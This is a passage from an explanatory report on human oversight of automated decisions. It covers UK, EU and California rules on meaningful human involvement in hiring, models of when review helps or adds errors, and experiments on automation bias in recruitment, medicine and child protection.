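The list is not exhaustive, and the reviewer should apply it to every decision about a person. The organisation should also record how the human took part. Applied to the hiring example, the draft would probably produce these results:

| Arrangement at the supermarket chain | Status of a rejection |
|---|---|
| The recruiter weighs the score, the answers and the CV, then decides | Meaningful human involvement |
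| The recruiter glances at a low score and confirms it | Solely automated |
| Rejections go out at six o'clock unless the recruiter stops them | Solely automated for every application the recruiter did not assess |
| A manager spot-checks one rejection in twenty | Solely automated for the other nineteen |
| A recruiter helped to design the tool, but nobody assesses individual applicants | Solely automated |
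| A recruiter looks at an application only if the applicant complains | Solely automated, because the review comes after the decision |

As the third row shows, an overseer on the loop is enough for most of Article 14 of the AI Act, but under the ICO's draft that person is not meaningfully involved in a decision about an applicant whose file they never opened.

The guidance does not appear to be final. The ICO consulted on it from 31 March to 29 May 2026, and Hogan Lovells (2026), a law firm, expected the final version that summer. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". The ICO must also prepare a statutory code of practice on the same subjects, which Leiu (2026), in *Automated decision-making*, expected later in the year.

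### What the ICO found among employers

The ICO published a report on recruitment alongside the draft. According to Inside Privacy, the regulator drew on conversations with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, research on public attitudes, and earlier audits of companies that build recruitment tools. The employers took part voluntarily, so they may not be typical.

*Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the ICO's report, says most of the employers it covers believed their tools only supported human decisions. The tools analysed application answers or skills tests and gave each candidate a "fit" score. Employers said they required hiring managers to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and to select candidates for the next stage by hand. They argued that this made the human involvement meaningful.

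The ICO concluded that, in practice, employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. Employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications. The ICO often saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates. Managers considered the people at the top of the list and either rubber-stamped the rejections of those at the bottom or did not intervene.

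In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool rates each candidate red, amber or green, and the hiring manager can see the rating and the candidate's answers. The manager was told in training to review every score, but concentrates on the greens, reviews some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red candidates' rejections as solely automated decisions.

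To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 200 people apply and the tool rates 40 green, 60 amber and 100 red. The manager properly considers all the greens and 20 of the ambers, so those 60 candidates have had a human decision. The 100 reds have had an automated one, and the employer owes them the safeguards in Article 22C. The ICO does not classify the 40 ambers whom the manager never reviewed, but if the manager rejects them too, its draft criteria suggest that those decisions are also automated, which would bring the automated total to 140.

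The manager in this case had the candidates' answers, the right instructions and apparently the power to choose differently, but made no real use of them. An organisation chart or a training certificate therefore cannot establish whether the involvement was meaningful. A rejected candidate cannot tell whether it was, because the manager clicks "reject" either way. The employer may not know either, unless its records show more than the click.

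The ICO contrasts this with a recruiter who reviews every candidate's score, profile and answers, has other material such as CVs, and then makes a final decision on each person. It accepts this as meaningful involvement. It also concedes that employers buy these tools to save labour. This creates a difficulty, because the more carefully a recruiter reads each file, the less time the tool saves.

According to the report, employers can lawfully either make human involvement meaningful for every candidate or accept that some decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. The ICO also expects developers to review how they design and market their tools.

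Other figures suggest that the problem extends beyond these 30 or so employers. The ICO cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 per cent of 1,000 British personnel and recruitment professionals reported automating rejections entirely. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, reports a government survey of organisations using AI, in which 84 per cent said they checked its outputs and 67 per cent reported significant checking. These figures are self-reported, and the recruitment report gives good reason to doubt what organisations say about themselves. The impact assessment nevertheless infers that solely automated decisions are rare, partly on the grounds that many organisations call their systems "decision support".

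EU regulators will look at the same question in 2027. They have chosen automated decision-making in recruitment for that year's joint enforcement action, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*.

### California and the proposed EU change

California defines human involvement in binding regulations. Its privacy regulator finalised them in July 2025, and businesses must comply with the duties on automated decision-making technology from 1 January 2027, Rijo reports. To count as involved, a human reviewer must know how to interpret and use the technology's output, review and analyse that output along with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision. If any of these is missing, the decision counts as made without human involvement and those duties apply.

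California's definition is close to the ICO's draft on understanding, information and authority. Since a glance is not an analysis, rejecting a candidate marked red after only a glance would probably count as automated in California too. The ICO's draft is more explicit about timing and spot checks, but it is only guidance, while California's three conditions are law.

The EU may also move towards permitting automated decisions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of a second Digital Omnibus bill, separate from the one that postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. PPC Land describes the proposal as replacing an individual right with conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The text would also state that an organisation may decide by automated means alone even if a human could have taken the decision. Governments seem to have resisted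 this. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that a compromise text in the Council, where member states negotiate, appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. In August 2026 PPC Land still described the law as "in flux". The existing prohibition remains in force until the EU adopts a change.

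## What has to be in place for oversight to work?

The hiring manager in the ICO's red, amber and green case apparently had enough information and authority, but still did not properly assess the reds. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and propose four conditions a person must meet to do that reliably: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. There has to be something the person can do to avert the harm, and the person has to know about it, be able to go through with it and want to.

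### The four conditions

*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The recruiter lacks it if clicking "invite" only sends the override to a queue that a manager opens once a month, after the interviews. Sterz and colleagues call such a button a pseudo-option. An unattractive option is still a real one, so a recruiter who could halt the whole evening's rejections over one doubtful score but decides not to still has causal power.

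*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, where it tends to go wrong and what an intervention would achieve. A recruiter who sees a score of 34 but doesn't know that the tool marks applicants down for career gaps has little reason to question it. The same is true if the tool failed to read the second page of the CV and the screen doesn't show this. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14 of the AI Act requires overseers to be able to interpret a system's output but doesn't mention its input.

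*Self-control* means that the person can choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep can remove it, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. A recruiter on the 180th application of the day, after hours in which nothing looked wrong, may have the necessary controls and information but no longer take in what is on the screen. The design of the job is more at fault than the recruiter's character.

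*Fitting intentions* means that the person wants to reduce the risks while giving due weight to other people's interests. A racist who overrides high scores for applicants of colour lacks them. A more ordinary problem is a conflict of roles. The recruiter is supposed to prevent unfair rejections and also to send store managers only the strongest candidates. If the recruiter can correct an unfair score only by inviting someone who looks weaker on paper, they have to fail at one of the two jobs, and the employer probably measures only the second. Designers cannot stop people with conflicting interests from doing the job badly, as *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) acknowledges, but more satisfying work may make good intentions more likely.

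The AI Act at least partly addresses an overseer's power, knowledge and self-control. Sterz and colleagues find little in it about intentions, because the law regulates what people do more than what they want. An employer, which sets the targets and bonuses, has more influence over intentions than a legislator.

Sterz and colleagues also use causal power, epistemic access and self-control to define moral responsibility. On their account, an overseer is effective if and only if they are morally responsible and have fitting intentions. If they are right, an employer cannot take away a recruiter's power to prevent a bad rejection and then fairly blame the recruiter for it. The personnel director may share the responsibility if the director had the same power, knowledge and self-control over the same risk. People's own sense of responsibility seems to work similarly. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes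 an experiment in which overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash, although feeling uninvolved doesn't prove that someone was uninvolved.

The definition is less useful for deciding a particular case. All four conditions come in degrees, and their definitions depend on words such as "sufficient" and "fitting". Sterz and colleagues defend this vagueness, because a factory robot may need a stop button while an admissions tool may need only a committee that can disregard it. But they don't say how much power or knowledge is enough in a given context, which a court would have to decide.

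### What organisations wrongly assume

Organisations often take these conditions for granted. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, lists twelve flawed assumptions in its briefing *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025). Seven of them are especially relevant to hiring.

| Assumption | Why it often fails |
|---|---|
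| The system will pass unusual cases to a person | Many systems have no way to detect that a case is beyond them |
| The output doesn't affect the person's judgment | It frames the choice before the person has thought about it |
| The person has the authority to disagree | They may feel unqualified, or fear the consequences if the system turns out to be right |
| A person and a machine together do better than either alone | The pair may combine human bias with inflexible software |
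| Explanations improve oversight | A simple, plausible explanation can make a wrong output more convincing |
| The person will make up for a weak system | Its errors may be subtle, and relying on a reviewer can delay repairs |
| The person knows when to step in | Many organisations never tell them |

In Poland, several of these assumptions failed at once. Between 2014 and 2019, the public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help each person received. Advisers were formally allowed to override the category, but they had little causal power in practice because they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when an override was appropriate. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

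The EDPS briefing draws on studies, audits and press reports, which show that each assumption can fail but not how often.

### Overseers at different distances

Even a recruiter who met all four conditions would see only one application at a time. Gaube and colleagues therefore describe oversight as an arrangement of several roles. Their *task layer* contains the job, the AI system, the people who use it and the organisation's rules for the work. An *oversight layer* surrounds it and contains the job of reducing risk, any tools that help with it, the overseers, and the time and reporting lines the organisation gives them. One person can have a role in both layers. The recruiter is in the task layer when choosing whom to interview, and in the oversight layer when judging whether a score is fit to use.

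Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight layer into real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. They apply this division to an AI system that rates recorded job interviews from 0 to 100. Software transcribes each applicant's answers, and a model trained on 1,000 earlier applicants evaluates the transcript. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower an applicant's rating.

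| Kind of oversight | Overseer | What they monitor | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hiring manager | Sound quality and transcription errors for one applicant | Ignore the rating and assess the applicant independently |
| Systemic | Technician | Ratings and fairness measures across groups over time | Warn the others or stop the system |
| Compliance | Compliance officer | Problems that the others report | Decide whether they are fairness issues, stop the system and propose a remedy |

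The hiring manager can keep an applicant from being rejected because of a garbled transcript, and the technician can see that the system underrates non-native speakers as a group. Neither can do the other's job, so they have to talk to each other.

Adding overseers can diffuse responsibility. In the hiring case they documented, Gaube and colleagues found that two formally designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. They propose defining the roles more clearly.

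Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends on professionals' relationships with one another, with developers and with the people affected. A recruiter who has a confident-looking score may stop asking a colleague for a second opinion, and over time both learn less about judging applicants. This is more an argument than a finding, but it draws attention to relationships that a diagram of roles can easily miss.

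### When review adds errors

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces harm. That requires comparing the results of human review with what the system would have done unsupervised, and the reviewer does not always do better.

Suppose a system makes yes-or-no decisions and errs on a share *e* of cases. A reviewer corrects a share *d* of the errors, and wrongly overturns a share *f* of the correct outputs. The uncorrected errors are *e*(1 − *d*) of all cases and the new ones are *f*(1 − *e*), so the final error rate is:

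*e*(1 − *d*) + *f*(1 − *e*)

If the hiring tool processes 1,000 applications and gets 5 per cent of them wrong, it produces 50 errors and 950 correct outputs. Suppose the recruiter corrects 40 per cent of the errors, leaving 30, but also overturns 3 per cent of the correct outputs. That adds 28.5 new errors on average, so the total rises from 50 to 58.5.

Review reduces the number of errors only if *de* is greater than *f*(1 − *e*), which means *d*/*f* must be greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. With a 5 per cent error rate, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one. This recruiter is about 13 times as likely to do so.

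The requirement becomes stricter as the system improves. Here is the same recruiter with four different tools:

| Tool's error rate | Ratio *d*/*f* needed | Errors per 1,000 before review | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 200 | 144 |
| 10% | 9 | 100 | 87 |
| 5% | 19 | 50 | 58.5 |
| 1% | 99 | 10 | 35.7 |

As the tool improves, the recruiter has fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to wrongly overturn. Once the tool's error rate falls below about 7 per cent, this recruiter does more harm than good. At an error rate of 1 per cent, even someone who caught every error would make the results worse overall by overturning more than about one in a hundred correct outputs.

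The table also assumes that the recruiter stays equally good throughout, which is optimistic. The EDPS notes that vigilance tends to decline when errors are rare, so *d* would probably fall, but *f* may not. According to In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, people who are responsible for a decision feel a strong need to contribute something, and simply agreeing with the machine feels wrong to them.

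A recruiter cannot catch more errors and overturn fewer correct outputs simply by deciding to. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses oversight with signal detection theory, which distinguishes between how well someone can tell wrong outputs from correct ones and how much evidence they want before they act. A recruiter who acts on less evidence will catch more errors but will also overturn more correct outputs.

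In the standard version of the model, a recruiter who is just as discerning as the one above but quicker to intervene might catch 64 per cent of the errors and overturn 10 per cent of the correct outputs. With the 5 per cent tool, the final decisions would then contain about 113 errors. An equally discerning but more cautious recruiter might catch only 24 per cent of the errors and overturn 1 per cent of the correct outputs, for a total of just under 48 errors. Of the three recruiters, only the cautious one, who catches the fewest errors, improves on the tool.

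### Unequal costs and selective review

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. Suppose the recruiter reviews only rejections, and the tool wrongly rejects 50 people out of 1,000. Each error the recruiter corrects then gives a suitable applicant an interview, and each error the recruiter adds gives an unsuitable applicant one. If turning away a suitable applicant is five times as bad as interviewing an unsuitable one, the ratio needed falls from 19 to 3.8, well below the recruiter's 13. Correcting 20 wrongful rejections counts for as much as avoiding 100 interviews with unsuitable applicants, and the recruiter added only 28.5 such interviews.

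If the recruiter reviews only invitations, the same weights make review harder to justify, because the errors to catch are the less serious ones and each mistaken override turns away a suitable applicant. With the same error rate, the ratio needed rises from 19 to 95. An employer that cared most about not losing suitable applicants would therefore have its recruiters reread the rejections, which the ICO found managers were skipping.

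The weight to give each kind of error cannot be calculated. CREATE's *Scurich SDT project Final Report* (2022), a study of aviation security from the University of Southern California, treats the acceptable trade-off between the two as an inherently subjective value judgment. Only the supermarket chain gets to choose the number, and the applicant who scored 34 would probably choose a different one.

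Reviewing fewer cases can also help. Suppose the tool flags its 100 least certain results, and these contain 30 of the 50 errors. Their error rate is 30 per cent, so the recruiter needs a ratio of only about 2.3. The recruiter corrects 12 errors and adds about two, and the total falls from 50 to about 40. Sterz and colleagues suggest this kind of preselection to help overseers concentrate. It works only if the tool's uncertainty is a good guide to its errors. Twenty errors remain among the 900 applications that nobody reads, and under the ICO's draft guidance any rejections in that group would be solely automated.

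### How many people it takes

Reviewing 1,000 applications a day takes 50 hours at three minutes each. If a recruiter can read attentively for six hours a day, the chain needs nine recruiters. A single recruiter would have less than 22 seconds for each application.

At thirty seconds each, the whole pile takes a little over eight hours, about one person's working day. An employer that budgets for one reviewer has therefore more or less chosen thirty seconds as the review time, even if nobody wrote down a quota.

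The chain has a strong incentive to choose thirty-second reviews. If a recruiter without the tool would need five minutes for an application, thirty-second reviews save 75 hours of work a day, while three-minute reviews save about 33. A careful review therefore means giving up more than half of the possible saving, and judging by the arithmetic above, it may not even reduce errors.

### Practical measures

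An employer can ask recruiters to record a provisional decision before they see the score, because people who have seen a score tend to notice the evidence that fits it. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an online word-puzzle experiment in which participants who saw an AI recommendation required less evidence to say yes than those working without AI, although overall accuracy did not differ significantly. Recording provisional decisions also shows the employer how often the score changed someone's mind, but it takes longer, and users tend to like such systems less.

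Planted test cases help reviewers stay attentive. Airport security uses a technique called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows screeners whether they caught or missed each one. The supermarket chain could mix in invented applications with plainly wrong scores. These would give recruiters a reason to keep looking, and the share they caught would estimate *d*. The chain should also plant applications with correct scores. Otherwise, it will learn nothing about *f* and may reward recruiters who override everything.

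Small tests give only rough estimates of *d*. If a recruiter catches 8 of 20 planted errors, the estimate is 40 per cent, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 19 to 64 per cent. Planted errors also test only for the kinds of mistake that somebody thought of in advance.

Protected time means that the employer sets a realistic minimum time for each application and adjusts hourly targets to fit. Without it, the recruiters who read most carefully look like the slowest workers. The employer also has to make it safe to disagree with the system. The EDPS argues that people can exercise real control only if they do not fear the consequences of an override. Sterz and colleagues think that being accountable may make overseers more attentive, but that someone who has to file a report after every override may let a doubtful output pass when they cannot easily explain their objection. The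 employer could also ask for reasons for a random sample of confirmations, so that agreeing no longer takes less work.

Recruiters also need to find out how their decisions turned out, or they cannot tell their good overrides from their bad ones. The chain can see how the people it hired perform, but not how rejected applicants would have done. It could fill some of this gap by interviewing a small random sample of low scorers each month, without showing the interviewers the applicants' scores.

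For the most serious decisions, a second reviewer can check the first. A second reviewer who sees the first one's decision has time to reflect on it and may spot a flaw in the reasoning, but may also simply go along with it. If both judge independently, neither can influence the other. Doing this for every application would double the chain's staff time from 50 hours a day to 100.

### What an override rate shows

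How often reviewers override the system is the easiest thing to track, because the software already logs it. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. The officers may have been rubber-stamping, but a perfect reviewer would also agree with the system in 95 per cent of cases if it were right that often.

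Three very different recruiters could produce almost the same figure with the 5 per cent tool and 1,000 applications:

| Recruiter | Overrides | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Catches 40% of errors, spoils 3% of correct outputs | 48.5 | 20 | 28.5 | 58.5 |
| Overrides 50 applications at random | 50 | 2.5 | 47.5 | 95 |

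An override rate close to zero may mean that nobody is reading the applications, or that the tool rarely errs and the recruiter is sensibly leaving it alone. A high rate doesn't prove diligence, because the recruiter may simply distrust software. For the same reason, an employer should never set a target for overrides, which recruiters could meet by reversing decisions at random.

Changes in the override rate are more informative. If overrides fall by half in the week after the personnel director doubles the hourly quota, and the tool and the mix of applicants have stayed the same, the recruiters have probably stopped reading the applications. A recruiter who overrides far less often than colleagues with similar applications may also deserve a closer look. To judge the quality of the overrides, somebody has to estimate both *d* and *f*, either with planted cases or by having a second person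 reassess a random sample of applications without seeing the score or the first decision. Some critics of human oversight want organisations to produce such evidence before they may rely on a human reviewer.

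## Do human overseers catch the errors of AI systems?

Psychologists began to study automation bias in the 1990s, mainly in aviation. In flight simulators, people with an automated aid missed problems that the aid had failed to report, and acted on false alerts. Medical researchers later found similar mistakes among clinicians who used software to read scans or choose prescriptions. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, summarised in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), covered 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with an AI system did significantly worse than the better of the two would have done alone, although the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. The combination usually beat both when the people were better than the AI, but adding people usually made the results worse when the AI was better. This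 is a problem for human oversight because organisations often buy a system believing it is better than their staff.

### A fair AI and a discriminatory one

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers prevent discrimination in hiring and lending (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). It recruited 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to.

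The applicants were real people. Earlier, 528 members of the public had done sums for five minutes and played a game in which they received a loan, saw it triple and decided how much to repay. Both groups of professionals had a financial reason to choose well. The personnel professionals earned money for each correct sum by one of the applicants they had hired, and the bankers earned whatever one of their borrowers had repaid.

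The researchers used the applicants' results to train two kinds of AI model. The "generic" models predicted performance from age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which lowered their measured accuracy from about 91 per cent to just under 85 per cent.

Of the professionals, 460 chose without AI, 474 had a fair model and 477 had a generic one. Those with a model saw its overall grade for each applicant and how each characteristic had contributed. The researchers also told them which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

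The warning made no measurable difference, and the professionals followed both kinds of model equally often. Even when a model graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, but those with AI earned no more than those without it.

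The discriminatory models still changed who got the jobs and loans. Professionals without AI had tended to favour women. This tendency disappeared with a fair model and became discrimination against women with a generic one. The generic models also shifted choices against Italians. A consistent shift of five percentage points is almost impossible to notice in one person's 12 choices, but across 1,000 choices that would otherwise have split evenly, it would move about 50 to the applicants the model favoured.

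Simple deference does not explain these results. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the professionals as averse to algorithms and conclude that they overrode the fair models partly to suit their own preferences. The data only partly support this. The professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices, but no more with either kind of AI than without one. Their own prejudices and the AI's both seem to have affected the decisions, with neither correcting the other.

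In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they saw themselves as representing their employer, and they were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer advice on when to override a recommendation.

The experiment simplified hiring. The personnel professionals earned about €6 on average, and participants criticised the choice of applicant characteristics and the format of the recommendations. The researchers also limited the models to the characteristics that the professionals could see, so the professionals had no information about an applicant that the generic model lacked.

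### Copying a biased recommendation

People followed the AI much more closely in an American experiment reported in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025). The 528 online participants screened CVs for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each round, they had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three candidates for interview.

Four of the candidates were similarly qualified men. Two were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified. Anyone who rejected him had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other, so the researchers could measure which group people favoured.

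The researchers wrote the AI recommendations themselves so that they could control the bias. The moderate bias matched what they had measured in real language models, or reversed it. Under severe bias, the AI recommended every candidate from one group and none from the other. Participants did not know that the study was about race. These are the results for high-status jobs:

| AI recommendations | Share of AI recommendations favouring white candidates | How often people favoured white candidates |
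|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

People assessing job candidates showed no significant racial preference without AI, but reproduced a moderately biased AI's preferences almost exactly. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Wilson says, "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." This slightly understates the problem, because people also accepted bias that was fairly obvious. When the severely biased AI recommended only one racial group, they followed its recommendations about 90 per cent of the time for high-status jobs and about 85 per cent for low-status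 ones.

Even participants who rated the AI's recommendations as poor changed their choices a great deal in response to some kinds of severe bias. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations before the screening task seemed to make people about 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes, but the individual comparisons behind that figure were not statistically significant.

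The four main candidates in this experiment were about equally good, so no single choice was a mistake. A recruiter who picks two white candidates and one Black candidate from four suitable people has done nothing visibly wrong, and it is reasonable to let a recommendation break a tie. The discrimination shows up only across many decisions, so finding it requires systemic oversight.

Most participants had little or no professional experience of hiring. In 345 of the 2,300 rounds they chose the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended. The researchers excluded those rounds, so the results describe people who were paying at least some attention.

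The professionals in the European study may have resisted the AI more because they could see real differences between the applicants, had money at stake and knew which applicants the model favored. Their decisions still moved in the direction of its bias.

### When correcting an error takes work

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) chose a task where experts had already established the right answers, unlike hiring, where people can disagree about them. They asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written these figures themselves and planted the errors. Each worker checked ten figures, and the researchers scored the last seven, of which four were wrong.

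Half the workers only had to mark a figure as incorrect. The others also had to find and type in the correct value, and they made fewer corrections, letting more wrong figures through but also rejecting fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68 per cent, against 66 per cent for the workers with the easier task, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the workers' characteristics.

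The extra work seems to have made people want more evidence before they objected, without making them worse at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. An employer that requires a written reason for every override might likewise see fewer overrides, both good and bad. Whether that helps depends on how often the system errs and which errors do more harm, as the earlier calculations showed.

Neither group did especially well. Someone who marked every figure as wrong without reading anything would have scored 57 per cent.

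The workers caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors that they could recognise only if they understood the reporting rules. Only 21 per cent accepted a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with a technical distinction. In hiring, a recruiter would probably notice a score attached to the wrong applicant more readily than one based on a misjudged career gap.

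Workers' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than their age, sex or ethnicity did. Workers sceptical of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, even though they rejected more correct figures. Offering a 75-pence bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers had no clear effect. It also did not matter whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all incorrect.

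These results may overstate how well human reviewers catch errors, because more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, and people tend to be less vigilant when errors are rare. The finding about attitudes is also limited, because fewer than half of the workers took the survey.

### Doctors and language models

Doctors have far more expertise than online workers, but trials with language models have not shown that doctors reliably improve on the AI. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early randomised trial with GPT-4. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), access to the model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In a later trial on treatment decisions, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer,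 and they did not clearly outperform the model alone.

A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues tested an AI that gave either the first or the second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, according to *AI Consilium*, but doctors working with the AI again did not clearly outperform the AI alone. These trials give hospitals a reason to provide doctors with AI, but they are weaker evidence that the doctor acts as a safeguard, because an AI that is usually right will improve the results of anyone who mostly follows it.

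*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies et al., 2026) reports separately what doctors did with good and bad advice. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions. After giving a first answer, they saw the answer from CORA, a system that uses a language model and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

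The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent when they used the system. They corrected 110 of their 215 wrong first answers and abandoned 23 of their 521 correct ones.

The physicians were less successful at catching CORA's errors. The study's counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 per cent, so the physicians would have been more accurate if they had accepted every answer. They gave the right final answer in 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong, but a wrong one in 67 cases where CORA was right.

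The citations helped physicians accept good advice but also made bad advice more convincing. In 48 cases, a physician started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. When no citation seemed to support CORA's answer, physicians kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign how convincing the citations were, so the questions with seemingly supportive citations may have been harder. But hospitals often expect doctors to catch errors by checking sources, and here physicians kept the right answer less often when a source appeared to support the wrong one.

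*AI Consilium* reports a similar result from an earlier experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports the most encouraging medical result, from a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without AI. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 of those met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. The definition leaves out cases that the pathologists would have got wrong anyway, so they did not necessarily catch the other 108 errors. Still, they rarely gave up a correct diagnosis because of the AI. Being able to examine the sample for themselves probably helps.

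### Child protection in Colorado

The best evidence that people can add something to an algorithm comes from a trial in a Colorado county, reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026). The trial studied social workers who decide which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate. Teams of about five meet each weekday morning to review the reports and each family's history, and they discuss each case until they agree. They send an investigator in about 30 per cent of cases.

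The algorithm scored each child from 1 to 20 on the risk of entering foster care within two years. It relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection services, did not use the new allegation, and made no recommendation. A child with a long history might therefore score 20 even though the new report did not describe abuse, while a child with no history might score low despite a clear allegation of sexual abuse. The workers knew this from their training and had full discretion to disregard the score.

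Between November 2020 and March 2022, the researchers randomly assigned families so that teams could see the scores for only some of them. The trial covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Where scores were available, the teams wrote them down in at least 73 per cent of cases.

The researchers then followed the children through hospital records. Without the tool, there were about 166 injury-related admissions per 1,000 children. With it, there were about 34 fewer, a reduction of 21 per cent, which is just short of statistical significance at the usual threshold (*p* = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is significant (*p* = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six components in advance, but not the index. All six fell, so the benefit is probably real, but the true reduction in injury-related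 admissions could easily be quite different from 21 per cent.

The teams achieved this by choosing better among families with similar scores, not by following the score. They investigated no more families than before, and no more of the high-scoring children. The children they chose not to investigate later suffered less harm than uninvestigated children in the control group. Among the children they did investigate, officials found existing injuries in about 11 per cent, compared with 6 per cent in the control group.

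In their notes, teams that had the score available more often mentioned siblings, custody and changes in the family's situation. Grimon and Mills think the score helped by saving workers effort in piecing together the family's history and letting them concentrate on what was new. Almost all of the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

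The tool may also have corrected a human bias. Without it, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median scores than other children with similar scores, a gap that largely disappeared when teams had the tool. But the trial included only about 170 Black children, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

### Would the score have done better alone?

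The Colorado trial compared workers who had the score with workers who did not. It could not include a group in which the algorithm decided alone, partly because state law requires an investigation of some allegations regardless of the score.

Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. They had outcomes for children on whom the score and the control group's workers would have agreed. For children whom the workers investigated but the score would not have selected, they assumed, in the algorithm's favour, that skipping the investigation would have done no harm. For children whom only the score would have selected, they tried a range of possible benefits from an investigation.

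Even with this head start, the score alone did worse under realistic assumptions than workers who used the score. But the difference in child harm was not statistically significant, so the estimate supports human discretion without proving that it prevented injuries. The evidence on fairness is stronger. Relying on the score alone would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than workers without the tool did, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm for those children.

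The researchers also considered whether the agency should require an investigation for the highest scores. Without the tool, children who scored 20 but were not investigated later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams could see the scores, the figure was 0.1. With the scores, workers were already finding most of the children whom a compulsory rule would have caught.

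### Judges who override

American judges also see risk scores when they decide on bail, sentences or parole. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research and found that judges often override the scores. The scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

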